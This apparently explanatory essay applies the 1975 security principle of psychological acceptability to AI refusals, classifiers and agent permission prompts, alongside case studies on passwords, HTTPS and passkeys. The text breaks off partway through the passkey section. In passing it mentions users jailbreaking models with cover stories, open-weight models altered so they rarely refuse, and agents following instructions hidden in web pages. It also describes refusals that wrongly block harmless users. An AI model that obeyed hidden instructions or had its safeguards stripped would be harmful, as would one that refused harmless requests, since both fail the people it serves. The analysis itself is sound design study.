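# Psychological acceptability of AI safeguards: why users bypass protection and how to make the safe path the easy one

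## The principle that protection must be easy to use correctly

Psychological acceptability is the computer security design principle that a protective measure must be easy enough for people to use correctly out of habit, and must match their existing idea of what they are protecting. When a measure fails on either count, people misuse it, switch it off or find a way around it. The principle dates from 1975, when it applied to measures such as passwords and file permissions. It now also applies to AI safeguards, which are the measures developers use to try to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Like a password, a chatbot's refusal or an agent's request for approval stands between a person and something they want to do, and how well it protects depends partly on what the person does next.

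### The definition and its two halves

The principle came out of work on Multics, an early computer system that many people shared. According to Smith (2012), Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from the security of Multics in 1974. The following year, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Most, such as "least privilege", concern the system's mechanisms. Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the access the job requires. The last principle on the list, psychological acceptability, concerns the people who use the system.

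The first half of the principle is about effort. The interface should be so easy that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". A mechanism that takes a careful user some thought to operate does not meet this standard. The second half is about understanding. People make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches their mental image of their protection goals than when they have to translate that image into a very different language.

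Either half can fail while the other holds. *Design Principles*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, gives the example of a password on a single file. Anyone can understand that the password unlocks the file. On a mainframe, where a program supplied the password, Bishop thought the extra work small enough to accept. On an interactive system, where people open files far more often, the same password becomes too great a burden, even though users understand what it does.

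Suppose the owner of a shared folder wants to keep one colleague out. The owner opens the settings and removes the colleague's name, which takes five seconds. But the colleague also belongs to a group that has access, so the folder stays open to them. The change was easy to make, but it failed because the owner was thinking about a person while the software was applying a set of overlapping rules. This example is invented, but Smith complained that with real file-permission screens, nobody can predict how a change will affect a particular user's access without a sophisticated knowledge of the existing permissions.

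Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings". A design that violates one of them deserves a careful review, which may find that the problem is unimportant or that the designer has already allowed for it. A deliberate obstacle can therefore violate the ease-of-use principle and still be justified.

### Two readings: less effort, or fewer surprises

Later authors have emphasized one half or the other, and Bishop emphasized effort. *Design Principles* defines the principle to mean that security mechanisms "should not make the resource more difficult to access" than it would be without them. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every mechanism, including passwords. Bishop softened it a page later, allowing that in practice a mechanism may add a burden that is "both minimal and reasonable".

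One of Bishop's examples is ssh, a program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. A user can store a key on their own machine without a password and then connect without typing one. Bishop counted this as satisfying the principle, and it does, but anyone who breaks into the user's account also gets the key. Bishop also wanted clear error messages. A program that rejects a proposed new password should give the reason. The exception is a failed login, which should not reveal whether the name or the password was wrong, because an intruder could use that information.

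Smith read the principle as essentially requiring the interface to reflect the user's mental model of protection, and argued that people will not use protections correctly if the mechanics make no sense to them. Smith thought passwords fail this test, because decades of advice about choosing and not sharing them had left many people's behaviour unchanged.

Bishop (2018) notes in the second edition of *Computer Security Art and Science* that Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek later refined the 1975 list. Their 2009 version of psychological acceptability is "least astonishment", which means that a mechanism should not surprise its users. Smith found this much clearer than the original and noted that passwords can be accepted under it, if grudgingly, because they may be a bother but no longer surprise anyone.

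The two readings can lead to opposite judgments of an AI safeguard. If a coding agent asks for approval eighty times a day, the eightieth request surprises nobody, so a designer who looks only for astonishment will see little wrong with it, while one who counts effort will see a great deal wrong. If a chatbot refuses to tell a cook which mushrooms are poisonous, rewording the question takes the cook perhaps half a minute, which might count as minimal effort, but the refusal makes no sense to the cook. It seems better to keep both tests, as Van Oorschot (2021) does in *Computer Security and the Internet* by listing "least surprise" and "user buy-in" as separate principles. Under the second, the path of least resistance should be safe.

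Theofanos and Pfleeger observed in *Shouldn't All Security Be Usable?* that little security research considered usability for about twenty years after the 1975 paper. In 2012, Smith judged that the field still ignored the principle more often than it followed it. Security designers gave it more weight than they once had, but they often put cost first.

### The safeguards on AI systems

A trained refusal is built into the model, which the developer trains to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A classifier is a separate model that labels a request, an answer or an action as allowed or not allowed, so that the product can block what isn't allowed. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions with other software, shows a permission prompt to get the user's approval before it does something like deleting a file. Before any of these safeguards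 apply, access checks limit a capability to people whose identity and work the provider has verified.

All of these can go wrong in ways that harm an innocent person. A false positive is a harmless request or action that a safeguard treats as harmful. Even when a classifier is accurate, false positives can outnumber correct blocks if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95 of them but also blocks one in every hundred harmless requests. It will then block 999 harmless requests along with the 95 harmful ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests will be harmless.

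A jailbreak is an attempt, whatever the motive, to make a model produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. The term covers attempts by a fraudster and by a nurse who tries again with a cover story after the model wrongly refuses a request. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and alter. Users can alter their copy so that it rarely refuses, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

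In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the 1975 list to AI agents. They warned that people are likely to disable an overly burdensome mechanism or not adopt it at all. In their own design, AgentSandbox, software writes the rules about which personal data an agent may pass on, and refines them according to how the agent's tasks turn out. This saves users effort, but it is less clear that it helps them understand the protection, since a user who never sets the rules may have only a vague idea of what they protect.

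Commercial products show a similar trade-off. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they tended towards one of two extremes. Some gave users a lot of control but interrupted them often, while others relied on an automatic reviewer that users could not see into or steer much. By the 1975 criteria, frequent interruptions demand too much effort from users, and opaque review fails to match their mental picture of the protection.

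### When a user goes round a safeguard

A simple sketch helps in thinking about who will follow a safeguard and who will bypass it. It is an illustration, and no experiment stands behind it. A user takes the safe route when

burden of the safe route ≤ burden of the bypass + loss the user expects from bypassing.

The expected loss is the chance that something goes wrong, as the user sees it, multiplied by how bad that would be for the user.

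Suppose a company lets its staff use a chatbot to draft replies to customers' letters, provided they first remove the customers' names. Before each draft, the employee ticks a box to confirm that the names are gone. Removing them takes ten minutes, while ticking the box and pasting in the unedited letter takes one. The employee puts the chance that the company will notice at one in a hundred and would give up 400 minutes of work to avoid the consequences, so the expected loss is 4 minutes. The bypass amounts to 1 + 4 = 5 minutes, compared with 10 for the safe route, so the employee ticks the box and leaves the names in.

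The company could have the chatbot strip out the names automatically, which might cut the safe route to one minute, less than the 5 for the unsafe route. Or it could leave employees to remove the names by hand and watch them more closely. For that to work, the employee's estimate of the chance of discovery would have to rise until 1 + 400p reaches 10, which happens at 2.25%, more than double the present figure. Closer watching may still be cheaper for the company, but it leaves every honest employee with ten minutes of work per letter.

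Hardly anyone actually makes this calculation, many people misjudge the risks badly, and some will follow even a very burdensome rule because they think it is fair. The sketch is useful mainly for showing where a designer can act.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get round a mechanism its "work factor", which they compared with the resources of a potential attacker. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values, which might be enough against someone who types each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers, because an attacker may get in through a flaw in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate how long it takes to find one. AI safeguards can also suddenly become easier for everybody to bypass, for instance when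 someone publishes an altered model that others can download.

The inequality compares only two routes, but a blocked user has four options. The employee can give up and leave the letter undrafted, or comply and spend the ten minutes. The employee can also work around the safeguard by ticking the box anyway, or leave by pasting the letter into a personal account with another chatbot, where the company's rule has no force. The last two are both circumvention, which covers anything a user does to get past or avoid a safeguard.

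When a request is blocked and the user sends no further message, the provider can't easily tell whether the user gave up or went to a competitor. If the user had a harmful plan, giving up is the result the provider wanted, but if the plan was harmless, it is a loss that nobody records. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a safeguard has prevented.

### Whom the safeguard protects

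The employee's comparison did not directly count the harm to customers if their names leak. That harm affects the employee's decision only as far as the employee cares about it or fears the employer. Some safeguards protect the person who uses them, such as a password on one's own files. Others protect somebody else, sometimes from the user. Refusals to help with a weapon and most access checks are in this second group.

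The wording of the 1975 principle fits the first case, because the phrase the user's "mental image of his protection goals" implies that the user has such goals and shares them with the mechanism. A better interface helps both the designer and a user who wants to protect their own files. But a user who wants to write malware has no protection goal for a refusal to match, and a more pleasant refusal will not give them one.

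Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared, remotely accessed system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. In one of their examples, an airline might not let reservation agents print passenger lists, so that a police request for a list has to go to the right level of management. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgement and discourages abuse. This is an early description of deliberate friction, the delay, effort or identification that someone imposes to reduce harmful use. But they did not include any of this in the principle of psychological acceptability.

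The newer work on AI agents mostly covers cases in which the user is not the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's requests are benign and that the danger comes from outside tools and other agents. In the proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, the most common adversary is the agent itself, which may misread a task or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. A permission prompt in such a system protects the user, so a user who approves everything without reading it is mainly giving up their own protection.

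Many safeguards protect both the user and other people. A confirmation prompt before an agent sends an email protects the sender from an embarrassing mistake and the recipient from spam. A chatbot's refusal to discuss lethal doses may protect the person asking or someone that person means to poison, but it protects nobody if the person asking is a pharmacist. The provider often cannot tell who is asking, so any burden it places on the poisoner also falls on the pharmacist.

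## Passwords and workplace rules that employees work around

In the late 1990s, the help desk costs of password problems at BT, the British telecoms company, were tripling every year, and BT's accountants objected. This led to the study *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), according to Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog from University College London. Adams and Sasse asked users about weak and shared passwords, which security staff at the time tended to blame on carelessness.

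### Why employees wrote down and shared their passwords

Adams and Sasse received 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from people at organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction firm, and let them raise subjects of their own.

Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down in some form. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to all. One employee blamed a rule that forced a new password every month. Half of the respondents also used related passwords, and many people tried to satisfy the rules with sequences such as name1, name2 and name3. These passwords were harder to remember because similar items interfere with one another in memory, so people wrote them down too.

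Employees at the technology company shared passwords for a different reason. The company gave each employee an individual password even for group work. The employees thought a group should have a shared password, and some told their colleagues their own. The construction firm had the opposite problem. Its departments had group passwords even for personal information such as email, and employees emphatically rejected them. The technology company wanted individual passwords partly so that it could trace who had done what, but most users had never considered that anyone might track them. The only one who had was using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that the colleagues would be blamed if something went wrong.

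Adams and Sasse argued that the rules had produced much of this behaviour. Security departments told users as little as possible because they believed that knowing how a mechanism worked would help attackers, so users guessed at what they hadn't been told. One employee thought a stranger was unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name, apparently unaware that cracking programs try whole dictionaries of words and names. When employees got round a rule, the security department concluded that they were careless and brought in stricter rules, which took more effort to follow and gave employees more reason to get round them.

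At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, users took exemplary care of their own passwords, which is good evidence against the idea that users never care. The rest of Adams and Sasse's argument relies on self-reports, and they had no comparison group working under looser rules. They learned a lot about how employees explained their workarounds, but less about how many workarounds a better rule would have prevented.

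The technology company did change some of its practices. It ran a cracking program against its employees' passwords and advised anyone whose password it broke. It also decided to let people with many passwords sign on once for all their systems. For teams, Adams and Sasse suggested a shared password for shared files and individual passwords for individual work.

### An encryption program that beginners misunderstood

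Employees who share a password usually know how to follow the rule, but the users tested in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) wanted to follow the instructions and mostly couldn't. They were using PGP 5.0, a program that encrypts email so that only the intended recipient can read it.

PGP gives each person a public key to share and a private key to keep secret. To write to a colleague, the sender encrypts the message with the colleague's public key, and only the colleague's private key can decrypt it. An ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door, so the program's pictures of keys and padlocks encouraged people to expect a single key to encrypt and decrypt messages.

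Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve people who used email regularly but could not describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and could use the manuals. A researcher posed as the team members and replied to questions and mistakes by email.

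Four of the twelve participants managed to send the secret encrypted so that their colleagues could read it. Three people sent it unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the software had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Another participant created five new pairs of keys, one for each colleague. Two of the four who succeeded had started with their own keys and corrected the mistake only after fairly explicit hints. One of those two then spent 25 minutes trying to decrypt a reply, without success.

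Twelve people are too few to estimate how often the public would fail, and Whitten and Tygar did not test a rival program. But the test was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the participants knew they were supposed to encrypt, while people sending an everyday email may not think about security at all. PGP 5.0 had an attractive interface by the standards of the day, with labelled buttons for each operation, but tidier buttons would not have helped users work out whose key to use.

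The two researchers proposed four conditions for usable security software. Users must reliably know which security tasks they need to do, be able to work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and feel comfortable enough to keep using the software. The researchers included the third condition because some mistakes are permanent. Once a secret has been sent unprotected, even briefly, the sender can't be sure that nobody has read it.

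### A limited budget for security effort

An employee rarely faces one security rule at a time. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected. They complied up to a limit, which the researchers called the compliance budget, and beyond it compliance fell.

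Suppose an employee will put up with 20 minutes of security work a day. Passwords take 8 minutes and encrypting files takes 7, which leaves 5 to spare. The company then introduces a 10-minute check on outgoing documents, which brings the total to 25. The employee has to drop something, and it may well be the encryption, because the manager is watching the new check. The company may end up less secure than before, even if all three rules are reasonable. These numbers are invented, and minutes are a crude measure of burden. According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden users perceive matters more than the burden anyone can measure, and it builds up from task to task.

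Bentham's Gaze describes a 2014 diary study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which participants recorded an average of 23 authentication events in 24 hours. Staff rearranged their work to log in less often, which delayed colleagues waiting for the results. Some returned their official laptops and refused to log in from home or while travelling. None of these people had broken a rule, but their employers still lost work. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that employees disobeyed security policies mainly because the policies seemed to conflict with productive work.

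Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is, or whether time spent on passwords reduces someone's willingness to encrypt files. The idea is still useful to a security manager, who would otherwise judge each new rule on its own. Beautement and colleagues recommended using the budget where compliance matters most, which in practice probably means dropping an old rule before adding a new one.

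### When ignoring security advice is rational

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research went further and defended the users who ignore advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, accepted that most security advice has some benefit. The trouble, he argued, is that advisers treat the user's time as free. Advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

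One of his calculations concerns phishing, in which a criminal sets up a fake website to collect people's passwords. Experts advised users to examine web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and supposed that each victim lost 10 hours sorting out the damage. He left out stolen money at this step, because American banks generally refunded it. The average user's expected loss was therefore

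0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

If following the advice to read addresses took one minute a day, users would spend about 164 times as much time on it as they had been losing to phishing, even if it prevented every attack.

The result depends heavily on the assumed minute a day, but even one second a day adds up to about six minutes a year, nearly three times the expected loss. That second would be worthwhile only if phishing caught about 1% of users a year and the advice worked every time. A better objection is that the 0.37% comes from a population that included people who were already careful. If they all stopped, the figure might rise, so the calculation is a stronger argument against adding new advice than against the habits people already have.

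Herley also claimed that users understand the real risks better than the experts who warn them, because experts talk about the worst case while users notice that it rarely happens. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the employee and the maiden name. Perhaps people can judge roughly how often something bad happens to people like them without knowing how attacks work. If so, they may be slow to notice when attacks change.

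### Harm that falls on somebody else

Unlike the user in the phishing example, who loses their own time, an employee who mishandles a password may expose customers. There is some evidence that employees give this risk too little weight. The people Adams and Sasse studied regarded personnel files and email as sensitive, but often considered customer databases and financial data less sensitive.

Herley's partial answer is that his test can add up the costs and benefits for everybody. He put total phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, whoever bore them. If 180 million online adults each spent a minute a day reading web addresses, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would come to $15.9 billion a year. The advice to read web addresses therefore costs more than it could save, even when the losses of banks and other users are included.

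A workplace rule could still be justified, because one employee's mistake can harm thousands of people. Suppose that each year one employee in 10,000 causes a leak by reusing a password, and that customers lose a total of 50,000 hours to each leak. The expected loss to customers is then 5 hours per employee per year. If the employee responsible loses 10 hours, the expected loss to each employee is under 4 seconds. A precaution that takes each employee an hour a year and prevents half of these leaks is well worth it overall, since it saves customers 2.5 hours per employee, but it saves the employee less than 2 seconds.

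In a case like this, Herley's reasoning explains why employees ignore the rule, but it doesn't show that they are right to. He wrote that the costs and benefits "have to be those the user cares about", which is sound advice for changing behaviour. An employer who wants to protect customers can make the precaution quicker or give employees a reason to care about a leak. Repeating how serious a leak would be is less likely to work if employees have never seen one.

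### The end of forced password changes

For decades, employers made staff choose new passwords every few months. The computer scientist Gene Spafford, whom Bentham's Gaze cites, traced the practice to 1970s military mainframes that were not on a network. Regular changes were meant to cut off a thief who had learned a password. If passwords changed every 90 days, a thief who learned one at a random time would keep access for 45 days on average. Cutting off access helps somewhat against a spy who wants to keep reading the files, but very little against a thief who does all the damage on the first day.

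According to *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), Bill Burr of NIST wrote the 2003 document that recommended mixing character types and changing passwords every 90 days. Many organisations adopted its recommendations.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether changing a password shuts out someone who knows the old one. They obtained the password histories of more than 10,000 closed accounts at their university, which had required changes every three months. The passwords were scrambled, so the researchers first had to crack them. They then trained a program on some of the accounts to learn which small edits people made most often, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", and had it try the most likely edits on the rest.

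An attacker who has stolen the file of scrambled passwords can test unlimited guesses. If the attacker also knew an old password, they could find a later one for 41% of accounts in under three seconds each. For 17% of accounts, this took fewer than five guesses, so an attacker could try them on an ordinary login page.

These percentages cover the roughly 7,700 accounts for which the researchers had cracked at least one earlier password, so weak passwords are probably over-represented. Even if every other account had resisted, the three-second attack would still have worked on about three in ten accounts overall. The researchers showed that a change often failed to lock the thief out, but they couldn't tell whether the rule also made people choose weaker passwords, because they had no accounts without forced changes to compare.

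Other evidence on that point was less direct. A post on the US Federal Trade Commission's technology blog (FTC, 2016) described a Carnegie Mellon University survey in which people who found the password policy annoying chose weaker passwords than people who didn't. Annoyance might lead to weak passwords, or people who care little about security might be easily annoyed. The post also described a mathematical analysis from Carleton University, which showed that frequent changes only slightly hinder an attacker who can test huge numbers of guesses. According to the post, nobody had yet run a controlled study of how forced changes affect users. But there had been even less evidence in favor of forced changes, since nobody before 2010 seems to have measured whether they worked.

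British government guidance advised against the old password rules in 2015. NIST followed in 2017 with rewritten guidance that organisations should not require periodic password changes. NIST explained that these changes give a false sense of security, because attackers can apply the same common edits that users make to their old passwords. Burr said that summer that he regretted much of what he had done.

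The current text, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is firmer. Organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but must force a change if there is evidence that a password is compromised. They may no longer require a mix of character types. A password that is the only proof of identity must have at least 15 characters. This is a new burden, but organisations must allow password managers, which can generate and fill in long passwords. They must also check each new password against a list of common and stolen ones and, if they reject it, tell the user why.

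Much of the work has therefore moved from the user to the organisation, which must limit failed login attempts and store passwords in a form that forces a thief to do a lot of computation for each guess. These measures do not stop phishing, which works equally well on long and short passwords and is one reason for the move to passkeys.

NIST also made one login method require more effort. Some systems used to send a login request to the user's phone, show a code on both screens and ask the user to approve if the codes matched. Attackers sent repeated requests until the user approved one to make the requests stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires the user to transfer a code between the devices, so that the user can't approve a login without taking part in it.

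### AI tools the employer has not approved

The interviews and calculations about passwords predate chatbots, so applying them to AI at work is an inference. In both cases, an employee has a job to finish and the employer's rule slows it down. But sharing a password with a colleague keeps the files inside the company, while AI workarounds often send data outside it, as when an employee pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account.

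"Unapproved AI" can describe several situations. An employer may have banned outside chatbots or never made a rule about them, and in either case it may or may not provide its own tool. An employee who has no approved tool and one who dislikes the approved tool can both appear in a survey as users of unapproved AI, although their situations call for different remedies.

Suppose that summarizing a contract takes two hours by hand and 10 minutes with a personal chatbot account, which the employer has banned without offering an alternative. If the employee weighs the risk of discovery as in the earlier example of the customer letters, it adds the equivalent of 4 minutes, for a total of 14 minutes with the banned chatbot, compared with 120 by hand. The ban alone would deter this employee only if the perceived chance of discovery rose from 1% to more than 27%. If the company instead provided an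 approved chatbot that did the job in 12 minutes, the employee would have a reason to use it even without extra monitoring.

A survey could separate the two causes by asking each person whether a rule forbade the tool and whether an approved tool could have done the same task. A company that introduced an approved tool without changing its rules would provide better evidence. If employees then used personal accounts less, the lack of an approved tool was probably a large part of the problem. The effect of a ban is harder to measure because a ban gives employees a reason to lie in the survey. Counting visits to outside chatbots on the company's network would work better, though it would miss anyone who uses a phone.

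An approved tool can also fail. If it demands a fresh login for every document or can't open the files people work with, it uses up employees' limited patience just as other security measures do, and some will go back to their own accounts. A ban may be justified even without an alternative, for instance in a clinic that can't find a provider it trusts with patients' records. But the staff will still have two hours of paperwork that a chatbot could do in ten minutes, so the clinic should expect some of them to be tempted to use one, and it may have to cut the paperwork.

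## Web encryption and passkeys: making the secure option the default

Web encryption spread by removing work, whereas password rules added work that many employees found ways to avoid. In 2015, more than half of page loads used an unencrypted connection, which anyone in control of part of the network could read or alter. By the summer of 2026, nearly everything people fetched from the web was encrypted in transit. Visitors did not have to learn anything, and most probably never noticed the change.

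### What a certificate does and why it was hard to get

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Even with encryption, a browser could connect to an impostor, so a website also needs a certificate. This is a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's web address. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust. If the authority's signature is genuine and the site can prove that it holds the matching private key, the browser connects without involving the visitor.

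Setting up encryption was difficult for site owners. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a one-year certificate from the five largest authorities cost an average of $178 in 2015. The owner also had to choose between confusing products, generate a key, prove control of the address and wait, sometimes for days. The owner then had to configure the server, which many did by blindly copying commands from a tutorial. Configuration alone often took over an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated when the certificate expired.

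A 2013 survey that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates on servers were correctly configured, and that owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

### How Let's Encrypt automated the work

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that a nonprofit organisation opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and no member of its staff takes part in issuing a certificate. The site owner installs a program, which then does the following:

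1. The program registers with Let's Encrypt by sending it a public key.
2. It sends an order that lists the web addresses the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters and a choice of ways to prove control of each address.
4. The program usually puts the string in a file at an agreed place on the website, and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string is there, whoever placed the order presumably controls the site.
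6. The program sends a formal signing request, and Let's Encrypt returns the certificate.

An attacker who can divert the site's traffic can pass the check in step 5 by answering in the owner's place. But the check takes the owner no effort, and some of the programs also edit the server's configuration.

Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for only 90 days, partly because few people would want to renew one by hand every quarter. This mild, deliberate friction encourages site owners to automate renewal. It seems to have worked, since in 2019 Aas and colleagues found expired certificates on 2.2% of the popular sites that used Let's Encrypt, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

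The zero price and the automation depended on each other. Let's Encrypt could give away hundreds of millions of certificates on a budget of about $3 million a year only because the process was automated. And a program can't renew a certificate unattended if somebody has to keep a credit card up to date. Free, automatic certificates mattered most to companies that host other people's websites. Helme noted in *The encrypted web is coming* that many of them had sold HTTPS as a premium extra. Once certificates were free, around 200 hosting providers built Let's Encrypt into their service. Some of the largest switched on encryption for every customer, so the owner of a small blog could have an encrypted site without knowing what a certificate was.

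### The share of encrypted traffic

Published figures for HTTPS use differ because they count different things. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser that use HTTPS. Let's Encrypt uses figures from Firefox (Willison, 2025), and ISRG (2019), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, published a mid-point for what appears to be the same series. The most recent figure, from TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), is based on data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

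| What the figure counts | Start | Around 2020 | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% | little change (2025) | Thompson and colleagues |
| Page loads in Firefox, worldwide | 39% (start of 2016) | over 80% (2019) | about 80% (December 2025) | ISRG; Willison |
| Requests by people on Cloudflare's network | – | – | 98.9% (June–July 2026) | TechnologyChecker |

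The Cloudflare figure counts requests, and opening one page can produce dozens of them, so it can't simply extend either browser series. It also excludes bots; with them included, the share is 94.59%. Both browser series rise steeply for about four years and then flatten.

Many of the unencrypted visits that remain in Chrome are to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. No authority can certify 192.168.0.1, because millions of devices use that address. On Linux, excluding private addresses raises the encrypted share of visits from 84% to nearly 97%.

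### What people did with certificate warnings

When a certificate has expired or belongs to a different address, the browser covers the page with a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often users continue past browser warnings, which security experts had assumed almost everybody ignored. It used data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of certificate warnings in Firefox and about 70% in Chrome.

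So people did pay attention to some warnings, and the large gap between the browsers suggested that design might matter. Felt and other Google researchers then tested six experimental certificate warnings in Chrome and recorded 130,754 showings. An imitation of Firefox's warning cut the share of users who continued from about 68% to 56%, while adding pictures to Chrome's own warning made little difference. The imitation closed only part of the gap, and the rest may have come from differences between the browsers' users or from how long each browser remembered an earlier decision to continue.

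A later redesign of the browser warning made the safe choice a prominent button and required an extra click to continue. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers had also wanted people to understand the risk, but reported that they failed at this. In terms of the 1975 principle of psychological acceptability, the redesign made the safe path easier without improving users' mental image of what was being protected.

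A user who continues past a certificate warning is not always making a mistake, because many warnings are false positives caused by site owners' errors. Suppose that of 1,000 warnings, 10 come from real attacks and 990 from expired or badly installed certificates, and that users can't tell them apart. If 70% continue, 7 people are exposed to an attack and 297 turn away from a harmless site. A better design that lowers the rate to 40% protects 3 more people from attack, but it also turns another 297 away from harmless sites.

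Now suppose that automatic renewal prevents 900 of the owners' errors. Only 100 warnings remain, and one in ten is real, up from one in a hundred. Even with the old design, only 27 people would turn away from a harmless site, and over time users would have more reason to believe the warnings. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why making the warnings more accurate took better-run servers rather than different colours or wording.

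### Chrome's default in 2026

Chrome used to treat sites with no certificate more gently, loading the page and putting a "Not Secure" label beside the address. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists the label's weaknesses: users may overlook it, it never appears when an unencrypted address immediately redirects to an encrypted one, and, most importantly, it appears only after the exposure has happened.

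Chrome now asks users for permission before it connects to a site over unencrypted HTTP. Google first turned this on for users who had chosen enhanced protection, then for everyone with Chrome 154, which came out on 22 September 2026 according to 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). Google says no other browser had done this by default.

The setting is designed to interrupt people rarely. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a user who accepts the risk for one site will not see the warning there again unless they stay away for at least two weeks. Private addresses are exempt. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. A warning on every unencrypted page would have interrupted roughly one page load in 50, according to Thompson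 and colleagues. A person who opens 100 pages a day would have seen two warnings a day. Repeated approvals are also a problem for people who use coding agents.

Google waited to introduce the prompt until encryption was common enough that people would rarely see it. If Chrome had introduced the same prompt in 2015, it would have interrupted people on most of the web, and many would have learned to click through it or turned it off. Secure connections are now the default in Chrome, but users can still continue to an unencrypted site or switch the setting off.

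Browsers also decide which certificates to trust. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Chrome's security team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting one older type of key used by certificate authorities, as part of the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Site owners whose hosts renew certificates automatically may not need to do anything.

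### Which changes took work away from people

Automation, free certificates, hosting defaults and pressure from browsers arrived within a few years of each other, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects. A low price alone was probably not enough. Most of the web stayed unencrypted even though the certificate authority StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 (it charged for cancelling one).

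Let's Encrypt mattered for small sites. By January 2026, W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found its certificates on 60.7% of all websites. But most page loads come from large sites, and most of those got their certificates elsewhere. In 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections from Firefox's test version. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) likewise attributed the encryption of most page visits to a minority of popular sites.

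Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362. At the end, only 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt, and some of those had switched from another certificate authority. So at least 11,551 of the newly encrypted sites, more than a quarter, must have used a different authority.

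A cost of $178 was never much of an obstacle for a large company. Advertising was a bigger one, according to Helme, because an encrypted page that loads unencrypted adverts can trigger a browser warning. Pressure probably did more to get these companies to encrypt their sites. Browsers began to label unencrypted pages, and in 2014 Google started to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. It is hard to say how much either contributed, since companies may have had several reasons to switch.

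The causes also differ in how they affected people's workload. Automation moved work from site owners to software, and hosting defaults moved it to the hosting company. Free certificates shifted the cost from site owners to donors, mostly corporate sponsors. Pressure from browsers and search engines gave owners a reason to do the work but didn't reduce it, and Chrome's new prompt adds a little work for visitors. Such pressure is much easier to justify when owners can comply for free in a few minutes.

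Even when it is the default, encryption only protects the connection to whichever site the visitor has reached, including a fake one. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, so a padlock in the address bar could reassure a victim. Browsers have since moved away from such signs, but phishing still works.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys. When someone sets one up, their phone or computer creates a new pair for that website, sends the site the public key and keeps the private key secret. A later login goes like this:

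1. The website sends the browser a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser notes the address it is actually connected to, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
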